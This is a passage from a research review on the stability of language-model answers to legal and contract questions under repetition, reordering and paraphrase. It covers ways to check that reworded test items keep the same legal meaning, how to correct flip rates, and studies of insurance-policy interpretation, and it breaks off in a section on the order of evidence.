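*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently ten systems read contracts. Nine were language models, and the tenth was Jev, a system that picks from set answers to questions about a document. For each of 30 contracts, each system labeled 17 statements as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned, for a total of 510 labels per system. The researchers then repeated the test twice, once with identical requests and once with the statements in a different order.

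| System | Labels changed by the repeat | Labels changed by the reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0 | 83 |

A single repeat can show that a system changes its labels even when the request stays the same, and roughly how often this happens across the whole set, but not how much that rate would vary between repeats. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) makes the same point about its own baseline, which is a sample of two because it came from two runs, regardless of how many items each run contained. The 510 labels are also not independent, because each response contained all 17 labels for a contract and an early change can affect the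 later ones.

For these reasons, Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn against subtracting the first column from the second to isolate the effect of order. Terra changed 33 labels on the repeat and 37 after the reordering, which is almost no evidence that order mattered. The two small Qwen models provide stronger evidence, because they reproduced every label on the repeat and then changed 51 and 83 after the reordering. But another order might have changed many more labels or far fewer. The reordering also changed the sequence in which the models had to write their answers, so either change could be responsible.

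A follow-up with four of the systems had a better design. For one statement in each of 30 contracts, the researchers made 12 identical requests and 12 that varied whether the other statements were visible, how many labels the system had to give and where the target statement came in the list. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label all 12 times on 29 of the 30 statements when the requests were identical, but on only 23 when they varied, a drop of 20 percentage points (95 percent interval about 7 to 37). Terra was consistent on 24 statements when the requests were identical and 22 when they varied, so most of its inconsistency occurred even when the request didn't change.

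### One kind of edit against any edit

Even when exact repeats agree almost perfectly, an answer may flip for reasons that have little to do with the particular change under study. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that repeats at temperature 0 changed the result on only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of items in three set-ups. Changing the prompt without changing its meaning produced a typical spread 11 to 58 times as large as the spread between repeats.

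The second baseline is an ordinary paraphrase. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent of the answers. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the result is not good evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier medical study, using paraphrases that altered about as many words as the edits being tested. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a statistically significant effect. The method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

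Exact repeats separate the effect of an edit from chance, while matched paraphrases separate the effect of one kind of edit from a general sensitivity to editing. Both baselines are needed to support a claim that describing a settlement as a loss changes a model's legal advice. If a neutral rewording of the same length changes the advice just as often, the word "loss" is not the reason for the change, though the advice is still unreliable. The gain-loss benchmark has a same-frame baseline for comparison.

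## Checking that two versions of a test item mean the same

A tester can use repeats and matched paraphrases to show that a new wording changed an answer, but has to check separately that the new wording still means the same thing. This check is harder in law than in most fields, because a single short word can decide who wins.

### Small edits with legal effects

The two versions in each row below share much of their wording.

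| First version | Second version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "The insurer shall pay within 30 days." | "The insurer may pay within 30 days." | A duty to pay becomes a choice |
| "He knowingly sold stolen goods." | "He recklessly sold stolen goods." | He no longer knew that the goods were stolen, but ignored a serious risk that they were |
| "Except during a strike, the supplier must deliver weekly and pay for delays." | "The supplier must deliver weekly and, except during a strike, pay for delays." | A strike no longer excuses a missed delivery |
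| "The firm dismissed her on 3 March 2024, and she sued on 10 April 2026." | "The firm dismissed her, and she later sued." | Nobody can tell whether she sued in time |

Replacing "and" with "or" in a contract can also change what each side owes, according to *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026). In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to dates and exceptions in legal texts to mislead models about which law applied.

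Whether an edit matters also depends on the legal rule. If an offence requires knowledge, changing "knowingly" to "recklessly" in the facts should turn a conviction into an acquittal. If recklessness is enough, the defendant is guilty either way. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the two versions should get the same answer.

Two versions of a policy question can also differ in the information they give. Suppose one briefing says a screening programme "halves the risk of death", and another says it "cuts the risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000". The first gives only the relative reduction, which would also fit a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent. Among 100,000 people, the smaller fall would save 10 lives and the larger 10,000. A model could sensibly recommend more spending after reading the first briefing than after the second. A test of wording alone must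 therefore state the starting risk in both briefings.

### Similarity scores

The easiest check uses a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The tester keeps a pair if the similarity of its two lists exceeds a threshold. The reworded instructions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93, above the commonly used threshold of 0.80. Human reviewers then checked whether the instructions still set the same task.

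The second check was necessary because two texts can have a high similarity score and still contradict each other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence saying that grant funding "may be available" with one saying that it "may very well be available". Their similarity score is 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, measured the problem with 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. The edits replace "must" with "may" or "before" with "after", for example, or multiply an amount by ten. On average, the original and edited sentences have a word overlap of 93 percent. Baral scored each original sentence against itself, its edited version and an unrelated sentence, then calculated a margin:

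margin = (identical score − edited score) / (identical score − unrelated score)

A method that ignores the edit has a margin of 0, and one that treats the edited sentence as unrelated has a margin of 1.

| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, an embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek as a judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

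All seven embedding-based methods had margins below 0.04. They can filter out off-topic paraphrases, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether a paraphrase preserves a legal duty.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The insurer must pay" entails "The insurer may pay", because a duty implies permission. The reverse doesn't hold. A tester who checked only the first direction would approve changing "must" to "may", so each version has to entail the other. Baral used a model trained to recognise entailment to score both directions, and took the lower score.

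This method's scores changed the most in response to the edits, but it would be hard to use as a pass/fail test. When a sentence was paired with itself, the model's score averaged only 0.78 and reached 0.99 in just 1.3 percent of cases, so a strict threshold would reject almost every valid pair. Baral also warns that these models train on many examples of negation and contrast, so their scores may reflect the form of the edits and not their legal effect. The test included no harmless paraphrases, so it doesn't show how many of those the method would reject.

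### Model judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same. Baral's judge gave the legally altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. Replacing "must" with "may" scored 4.72 and the opposite change scored 8.02, although both alter the law. This was partly because the judge was instructed to deduct one point per legal error, and a complete reversal can count as one error. When different instructions were compared, a simpler request raised the margin from 0.421 to 0.687.

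Judges are also more likely to miss a change when the surrounding text is different too. Kaliutau's *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) changed one qualifier, such as "roughly" to "exactly", in each of 80 general English passages. Four models judged each passage with only that edit, and then a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the edited sentence. In a third condition, the judges also received a short checklist covering negation, certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the change.

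| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

In one case, DeepSeek approved a reworded passage and described the edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". This is a serious weakness for legal tests, since a full paraphrase rewords everything. The checklist is an easy improvement, but Kaliutau did not measure how many valid paraphrases it would reject. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 versions that differed from the original only in a heading.

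Requiring two judges to agree catches more errors but also discards more good items. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applied this rule to 529 edited restaurant reviews that people had already labeled. The two judges rejected 84 percent of the failed edits, but also half of the correct ones. Failed edits fell from 17 percent of the sample to 6 percent of the accepted pairs. In a separate test with planted errors, 52 to 88 percent of minor factual changes passed both judges because the rule allowed small differences. In a legal scenario, such a change could alter the date that determines whether a claim is in time.

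### Expert review

Lawyers know which details matter, but they often disagree about how much of a text's meaning a rewrite keeps. Baral reanalysed 297 insurance clauses first released with *JUDGEBERT* (2025). A model had simplified the clauses, and five law students had rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplified version kept the legal meaning. The highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart on 63 percent of the clauses. Three of the students gave an average of 7.61 and the other two an average of 4.34, so the result of a review could depend heavily on the reviewer. Baral knew of no other collection, in any language, annotated for how well legal meaning is preserved.

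High agreement between reviewers is not enough either. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered contracts so that they contradicted themselves or the law in *Better Call CLAUSE*. Three reviewers confirmed 98.58 percent of the contradictions they checked and agreed almost perfectly with one another. But all three were experts in language processing, and a model had already filtered the items. The study's one legal expert confirmed that the categories of error were realistic, which is a different task from checking individual contracts.

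More specific questions may help reviewers. *PROSE* (2026) instructs a model reviewing altered Chinese criminal cases to check whether the other material facts are the same, whether the new facts satisfy the legal doctrine and whether the change is small. A lawyer could answer the same questions, and separate answers would show whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or the law.

### Writing versions that match

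A tester can avoid some of these problems by writing minimal edits by hand. Purushothama and colleagues used nine fixed forms of the question for all 138 of their insurance scenarios and left the facts and policy text unchanged. A tester can read nine templates closely, but a mistake in one would affect every scenario.

Equivalent questions can also differ in difficulty. One of the nine forms asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that the policyholder is *not* covered. "Yes" then means "covered", and the researchers acknowledge that this wording is complex even for people. A changed answer may mean that the model lost track of the negatives rather than that it read the policy differently. A useful check is to leave out the four forms that most often produced a minority answer. The answers were still unanimous in only 33 percent of the scenarios.

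Researchers can also generate every version from one structured description. For their gain-loss benchmark, Zhang and colleagues recorded each scenario's decision, possible benefit and harm, and uncertain outcome. Templates combined these details with four probabilities and three framings, giving 12 prompts per scenario and 2,880 in total. A program checked that the two probabilities in each gain-loss pair added up to 100 percent.

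This makes it hard to accidentally drop a date or exception that the description includes. It won't reveal whether a template makes one version sound more alarming, so people still have to read the generated questions. Templates also produce stiff, repetitive questions. For a further test, Zhang and colleagues wrote conversational versions of 40 scenarios by hand, and two of the researchers reviewed each one before running it.

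### Four procedures compared

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened paraphrases of questions about a different kind of decision. They asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object at greater risk, such as a camera in water. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded the 285 questions. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, checked that each new version had the same meaning and task, read naturally and was substantially reworded. The researchers dropped any version that either model rejected on any point.

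| Study | How the versions were made | Who checked them | What happened to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo reworded facts from human-rights cases; GPT-4 reworded forecasting questions | The researchers, by hand | Removed from the forecasting set |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Nine fixed question forms | The researchers designed the forms | They kept the difficult form and discussed it |
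| Zhang and colleagues | Templates filled from structured descriptions | A program, then two annotators for all 240 scenarios | Revised and reviewed again |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each question | Two model judges; the researchers read 50 versions | Dropped without repair, leaving 262 of 285 |

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some paraphrases that a reader could take to describe a different event. The risk is greatest where their human-rights test rewords the fact that the model weighted most heavily, because a slip there is especially likely to affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues had people review every scenario, the most thorough human check of the four, but they don't report how many scenarios failed at first or how often the annotators agreed.

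Li and colleagues report the most about their exclusions, and they did not use the tested models' answers to decide what to drop. They found no changes of meaning in the 50 versions they read. If those were a random sample, up to about 6 percent of the accepted versions could still have a changed meaning (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). One accepted version also reversed the original's order by describing the object before the dog, so the test didn't separate the effect of wording from that of order. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the tested models. Any version it judged to have a different meaning was excluded, which may have made its answers look more stable.

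### How invalid pairs inflate a flip rate

Let v be the share of pairs that are invalid because their two versions ask different questions. If c is the flip rate on those pairs and f is the flip rate on valid ones, the observed flip rate is:

F = (1 − v)f + vc

Rearranging gives the rate that the tester wants:

f = (F − vc) / (1 − v)

Suppose a tester observes flips in 200 of 1,000 pairs, so F is 20 percent. If 8 percent of pairs are invalid (v) and 60 percent of those flip (c), then 48 of the 80 invalid pairs flip. The other 152 flips come from the 920 valid pairs, so f is about 16.5 percent. Invalid pairs therefore account for nearly a quarter of the apparent inconsistency. Subtracting the repeat baseline would not remove their effect, because exact repeats use identical text.

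Invalid pairs can also hide differences between models. A careful model should change its answer when "must" becomes "may", so it could have a high c. With v still at 8 percent, suppose one model flips on 2 percent of valid pairs and 90 percent of invalid ones, while another flips on 8 percent and 20 percent. Both have an observed flip rate of about 9 percent, even though the first flips a quarter as often on valid pairs and responds more reliably to real changes in meaning.

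The correction is accurate only if the estimates of v and c are. If reviewers find 8 invalid pairs in a random sample of 100, the 95 percent interval for v runs from about 3.5 to 15 percent. With c fixed at 60 percent, f could then range from about 13 to 19 percent. Eight pairs are also too few for a good estimate of c. Removing invalid pairs before the test is better than correcting for them afterwards.

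### Exclusions, disagreements and what to publish

A tester who rechecks only the pairs that flipped will bias the result. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would remove the 48 invalid flips but leave in the 32 invalid pairs that didn't flip, giving 152 flips in 952 pairs, or 16.0 percent. That error is small, but a reviewer who knows that an answer changed may find reasons to call the versions different. If this reviewer also removes 30 valid flips, the rate falls to 122 in 922, or 13.2 percent. Reviewers should finish before the models answer, or at least not see the answers.

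Even a blind screen can exclude the wrong pairs. If judges reject anything unusual, the remaining paraphrases may be the easiest ones, and the flip rate will describe only those. Reporting results under several acceptance rules helps guard against this. *Decodability Is Not Validity* did so, and the rankings of the methods it compared stayed much the same, though effect sizes changed on one dataset. Pairs on which qualified reviewers disagree belong in a separate category, because a changed answer there may reflect a real dispute about meaning.

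Outsiders need the underlying data to repeat these checks. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) is a good model. For each of its 8,000 pairs of criminal cases, it includes both versions, the type of edit, whether the edit should change which statutes apply, and an explanation of the legal effect. A dataset should also include the rejected pairs, the reasons for rejecting them, and each reviewer's qualifications and separate verdicts. The public version of the insurance ratings left out which student gave which score, so Baral had to return to the raw files to find that the students formed two groups. Each item also needs a jurisdiction and a date, because two wordings that are equivalent under today's statute may not be after it is amended.

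## Rewording legal questions

In one of the 138 scenarios that Purushothama and colleagues gave to language models, Steve's car insurance covers damage to car accessories while they are "in or on the car". A minor accident damages his GPS navigation system, and he files a claim. Everyone agrees on the facts and the text of the policy, but the policy's definition doesn't say what counts as an accessory. The claim therefore depends on whether an ordinary speaker of English would call the GPS system an "accessory".

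Judges usually settle such questions with their own intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally with surveys or searches of large text collections. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes how Judge Newsom found dictionaries unhelpful in the trampoline case. One definition suggested that landscaping had to be natural, which would exclude walkways, and another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. ChatGPT's definition covered both practical and aesthetic changes, which matched the judge's own sense of the word. That definition didn't decide the case, because the contractor had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment.

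In a later case, Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The definitions varied slightly but consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. Because he repeated the same question, the results can't show whether different wording would have changed the answers.

### From 20 paraphrases to 2,000

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested a model that read the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and predicted whether a state had violated someone's rights. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase the facts and checked whether the prediction changed. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the tester can also look inside the model to find the fact that influenced it most, then reword that fact.

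A black-box test with random paraphrases estimates how often an innocent change of wording alters the answer, while a white-box test estimates what a determined person with access to the model could achieve. Fluri and colleagues found that inconsistencies were rare on typical inputs and more common when they searched for them. In chess, a targeted search found up to nine times as many failures as a random one. The human-rights experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but the difference between random and targeted testing still matters in litigation, where each side has a reason to search for a favourable wording.

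In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. They tested the effect of wording with 20 machine-generated paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios. Even if a model gives the same answer to all 20 paraphrases of a question, up to about 14 percent of similar wordings could still produce a different answer, at 95 percent confidence. With 2,000 paraphrases, that limit would fall to 0.15 percent.

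Jonathan Choi ran a larger version of this test in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of the same five scenarios, and measured the probability of one possible answer relative to the other. The results depended heavily on the wording, the model and how he extracted an answer from its output.

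Probabilities can vary widely across wordings even when the flip rate is low, because the same party may be the more likely winner under every wording. That spread still matters to a judge who uses the probability to measure how clear the contract is.

Choi's paraphrases also may not all preserve the original meaning. They reworded the scenario and the disputed term as well as the question, and Purushothama and colleagues note that some of the changes were substantial. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be a proper response to a changed question. Checking all 10,000 paraphrases would take a lawyer about 167 hours at one minute each. With only five scenarios, the experiment also covers the range of possible wordings better than the range of contract disputes.

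In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein objected more broadly that the results reported by supporters of these methods are brittle, and that no experiment can show that a model's interpretation is correct, because there is no accessible set of correct answers about legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman responded in *Generative Gap Filling* with a test that had known answers. They hid a negotiated term in a real contract, then asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. The models were right 88 percent of the time, practising lawyers 59 percent and lay people about half the time.

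Different models and prompts kept giving the same answer, so rewording a legal question does not always change the result. But these models had the rest of a contract to work from. In Steve's case, a model has only a sentence or two of policy text and its general knowledge of the word "accessory", so the question's wording could have more influence on the answer.

### Nine ways to ask the same question

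Purushothama and colleagues used many scenarios and a few controlled wordings, the opposite of Choi's approach. They first presented the work in November 2025 as *Not ready for the bench*, whose subtitle called legal interpretation by language models "unstable and uncalibrated to human judgments". Under the later title, *Prompting from the bench*, they make the narrower claim that training on a very large amount of text is not enough to prepare a model for legal interpretation.

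The narrower claim fits the models tested better. Fourteen of the 15 were open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. GPT-2 had fewer than one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the others had between one billion and 70 billion. These 14 models had little or no training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. The other model was GPT-4, a commercial model from 2023. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, so little of the variation they found came from random sampling.

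For each model and scenario, the minority verdict is the one that fewer of the nine question forms produced. The table shows how often each form produced it.

| Question about the policyholder | Meaning of "yes" or "A" | How often it gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Covered | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Covered | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | Not covered | 24% |
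| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | Not covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Covered | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | Covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Covered | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | Not covered | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | Not covered | 61% |

The models gave the same verdict on all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This count hides differences between the models because it treats a single odd answer out of nine as a failure. A more informative measure, the average share of minority verdicts, was 32 percent across all the models, not far below the 36 percent that coin flips would produce. GPT-4 had the lowest share of the 15 models, at 18 percent. In 125 of its 138 scenarios, no more than two of its nine verdicts differed from the rest.

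Some models' answers hardly depended on the scenario. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. Both versions of the smallest Llama model always answered "covered". The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered "covered" in 80 scenarios before it was trained to follow instructions, and in none afterwards.

The researchers compare models that always give the same answer to stopped clocks, because such models look perfectly consistent until the question changes the meaning of "yes". If a model always answers "yes" and always picks the same letter, its answers will amount to one verdict on five of the nine forms of the question and the opposite verdict on the other four, in every scenario. The small Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four in 129 of its 138 scenarios, close to what a fixed answer would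 produce.

### Agreement with ordinary people

A model that is sensitive to wording could still be useful if the best wording produced answers like those of ordinary speakers. To check this, Purushothama and colleagues used an earlier survey in which 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same scenarios, about 30 people per scenario. They measured how closely each model's preference for "covered" followed the share of people who chose it. Their measure, R², is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight line through the model's scores explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

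GPT-4 scored 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, and the best Llama model scored 0.52. No other model scored above 0.27 on any form of the question. The researchers used the human answers to set the most favourable cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". With that cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83 percent of the scenarios, compared with 61 percent for a model that always answers "covered".

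GPT-4 could also appear confident when it was wrong. In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from water that suddenly escapes from an "internal source", and it gives burst pipes and faulty appliances as examples. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 points higher than "not covered".

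Purushothama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eric Martínez that found a similar level of agreement. GPT-4 matched the majority lay answer on 78 percent of questions from decided US cases, and on 83 percent where the lay majority was clear. Martínez considers this good enough to be useful, since lay people, lawyers and judges also disagree. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in every five or six cases too many, especially when the model gives no reliable sign of which answers are wrong.

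### Newer models and other legal tasks

These numbers shouldn't be applied to the leading models of 2026. In the follow-up by Petersen and others, GPT-5 was fairly robust to the question's form when it reasoned before answering, though that study used fewer forms. Results for other recent models vary by model and task.

People who need legal help don't write like lawyers, and *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tests whether this affects how well language models handle legal problems. It takes expert descriptions of problems from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks for language models, and rewrites them first in calm everyday language and then in the language of someone in distress, leaving the instructions and scoring unchanged. One of the three leading models tested did almost equally well on every version, while another got significantly worse as the language moved further from the expert version.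 Sometimes the distressed version improved the answer because its added emphasis made the problem clearer.

Emphasis of this kind can also convey information. A tenant who writes "they changed the locks while my kids were inside!!" has stressed a fact that an expert's summary might mention only in passing. If the model gives a better answer to one version, the two may have conveyed slightly different information. The robust model is the stronger evidence here because it shows that a model can handle all three styles on these tasks.

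Constitutional reasoning seems to be harder. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports 196,000 evaluations of 19 models. The models labeled less than 70 percent of the items correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments influenced them heavily. The open reasoning models and GPT-4o did worse than some mid-sized open models that don't reason before answering, so reasoning first doesn't guarantee robustness.

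Rewording may also change answers more when the judgment is a matter of degree. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests of reworded grading instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess flip rate of 3 points when it judged whether statements were true, but 18 points when it rated how coherent summaries were. The coherence scale had five possible answers, which explains part of the gap. The question of whether a GPS system is an "accessory" has only two possible answers, but it also requires a judgment of degree.

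A model that recognised unclear text could warn its user that the answer might depend on the wording. Scher tested GPT-4 Turbo by asking whether disputed text was ambiguous, meaning that it could reasonably be read in more than one way. Many judges look at a statute's history only if they first find its text ambiguous. Scher read the model's probabilities directly, which measures its confidence better than repeating the question. Across eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the model disagreed with the court half the time.

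With so few cases, the long-run rate of disagreement could be from about 16 to 84 percent. The courts' findings are also an imperfect standard, because judges differ in how clear they think a text must be. Scher's result gives a judge no reason to trust GPT-4 Turbo's answers about whether a text is clear, though it doesn't show that the model was guessing.

### Rewording the rule

Most of these experiments change the question or the facts, but *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) changes the rule. Its 12 rules were standards for grading conversations between a counsellor and a client, for example that the counsellor should ask about the client's situation before giving advice. They were not law, but they contained negations, conditions and exceptions, as statutes and insurance policies do.

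Han and Kim wrote each rule in four ways. The affirmative version required the counsellor to do something, and the negated version stated the same requirement as a double negative. The conditional version applied the rule only in certain cases, such as "if the client has not asked for advice", and the exception version stated the rule but said it did not apply if the client had asked. Six inexpensive models judged whether the counsellor had met the rule, violated it, or acted in a situation where the rule did not apply. The table gives results for 144 short constructed conversations, averaged over the affirmative-negated and conditional-exception pairs.

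| Model | Changed verdicts, rules in Korean | Changed verdicts, rules in English | Agreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% | 0.74 |

The last column measures agreement, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 nano changed the most verdicts when the Korean rules changed form, but it was also the least consistent on identical requests, so random variation accounts for part of its 24.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated versions in 3.5 percent of cases in Korean and none in English.

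A model can state the facts correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In one case, a negatively worded Korean rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The counsellor did summarize, and Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its explanation, but it concluded that the counsellor had violated the rule. It gave the right verdict when the Korean rule was worded affirmatively, and under both English versions. A lawyer who checked only whether the explanation got the facts right would have missed the mistake.

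Claude wrote all the rules and conversations, and nobody reviewed them before the test, so some versions may be less equivalent than intended. Some of the changed verdicts may also be harmless. For example, if a rule doesn't apply because the client asked for advice, one version might lead to "met" and the other to "not applicable", with the same practical result. The Haiku error does matter, because in law, mistaking what a rule forbids for what it requires would decide the case for the wrong side.

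### Would a classifier avoid the problem?

Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism of language models and offer their own product, Arbitrus, as the solution. They describe it as a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. They report that in a "mini-Choi test" it gave perfectly consistent answers across every version of the prompt, with no invented content. They also argue that a judge's highest aim is consistency, provided that people can amend the results.

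The claim comes from the people who built Arbitrus and have a commercial interest in its success, so an independent test would be useful. A classifier does avoid one source of variation, because it doesn't write a long answer in which an early word choice can affect the conclusion.

But a classifier also takes the question's wording as input, so rewording can affect its answer. Purushothama and colleagues limited each model to two verdicts, and the choice still depended on the form of the question. In the contract test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Jev also chose from set answers, yet it changed 8 of its 510 labels when the statements came in a different order. A well-designed classifier may be less sensitive to such changes than a chatbot, but its design alone doesn't guarantee perfect consistency.

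Perfect consistency would not show that the answers are good, since a classifier that always outputs a ruling for the defendant would also pass Choi's test. A convincing test of Arbitrus would use new disputes, paraphrases written by someone outside the company, and pairs of disputes in which a changed fact should change the result. It would also measure how often the system's answers were defensible.

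### What a new wording may change

When rewording a legal question changes a model's answer, one likely cause is a pull towards "yes". To estimate it, researchers can ask a model whether it agrees that a policyholder is covered, and then whether it agrees that he is not. If the pull is equally strong in both forms, it raises the share of "covered" verdicts in the first by as much as it lowers it in the second, so its size is half the difference between the two shares. For the largest Llama model trained to follow instructions, the share was 46 points higher in the first form, which puts the pull at about 23 points.

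A model that tends to answer "yes" may still give "yes" a higher probability in the scenarios where it is the better answer, whereas a model that ignores a "not" should give verdicts opposite to people's judgments. Purushothama and colleagues found signs of both. When they asked the same Llama model whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, nearly all its verdicts were "not covered", but its probabilities were still weakly related to human opinion. On some other questions containing "not", models' scores were negatively related to human opinion.

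Rewording can also change which result the model treats as the default. "Is Steve covered?" may suggest that he has to show why the insurer should pay, while "Is Steve not covered?" may suggest that the insurer has to show why it shouldn't. US courts commonly require the policyholder to prove that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. Rewriting a condition as an exclusion could therefore shift the burden of proof to the insurer, and a different verdict may then be correct.

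A model that relies on what is normal in a deal may look robust because it gives the same answer however a lawyer words the question, yet be wrong each time for a client with an unusual contract. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of their models' success came from general knowledge of how such deals work, and one-third from the specific language of the contract. The models were nearly perfect when the term hidden from them was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual.

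The wording of a question may also make one term more prominent. Every question in the insurance study began by asking the model to consider "just how" ordinary speakers would understand a particular word. This focuses attention on "accessory" and away from the rest of the policy, such as the requirement that the item be in or on the car. The sentence that reversed Ministral's answer about the trampoline may have worked similarly, by prompting the model to consider names other than "landscaping".

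A tester could use four versions of Steve's question to distinguish a tendency to answer "yes" from the effect of emphasising one term. Two would ask whether he is covered and two whether he is not, and one of each pair would omit the instruction to focus on "accessory". If the verdict changes with whether "yes" means covered or not covered, the tendency to answer "yes" is the more likely cause. If it changes only when the instruction is removed, the emphasis on "accessory" is more likely, although removing the instruction may also change the task from reporting ordinary usage to deciding the claim.

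## The order of evidence and arguments

A lawyer can leave out loaded words but still has to put the material in a case file in some order. In an insurance claim over a collapsed roof, the evidence could start with the report that attributes the collapse to a storm or the one that attributes it to rotten timber. The arguments could start with the owner's or the insurer's. The closing question could ask the model to choose "owner or insurer" or "insurer or owner". A model may be sensitive to the order of the evidence, the arguments or the answer options without being sensitive to the other two.

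Probability theory explains why the order of evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty start at 1 to 1. The incriminating evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The exonerating evidence is half as likely if the defendant is guilty, so it multiplies them by ½. The probability of guilt first rises to 80 percent if the incriminating evidence comes first, or falls to 33 percent if the exonerating evidence does, but it ends at 67 percent (odds of 2 to 1) in either order. If the two pieces of evidence are related, the multipliers depend on the order, but their product does not.

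### Evidence of guilt and innocence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order using summaries of six real Polish criminal cases. Each summary began with the charges, followed by one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The researchers varied which part came last and asked the model to rate the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The model always gave a rating at the end, and in about half of the trials it also gave one after the first part.

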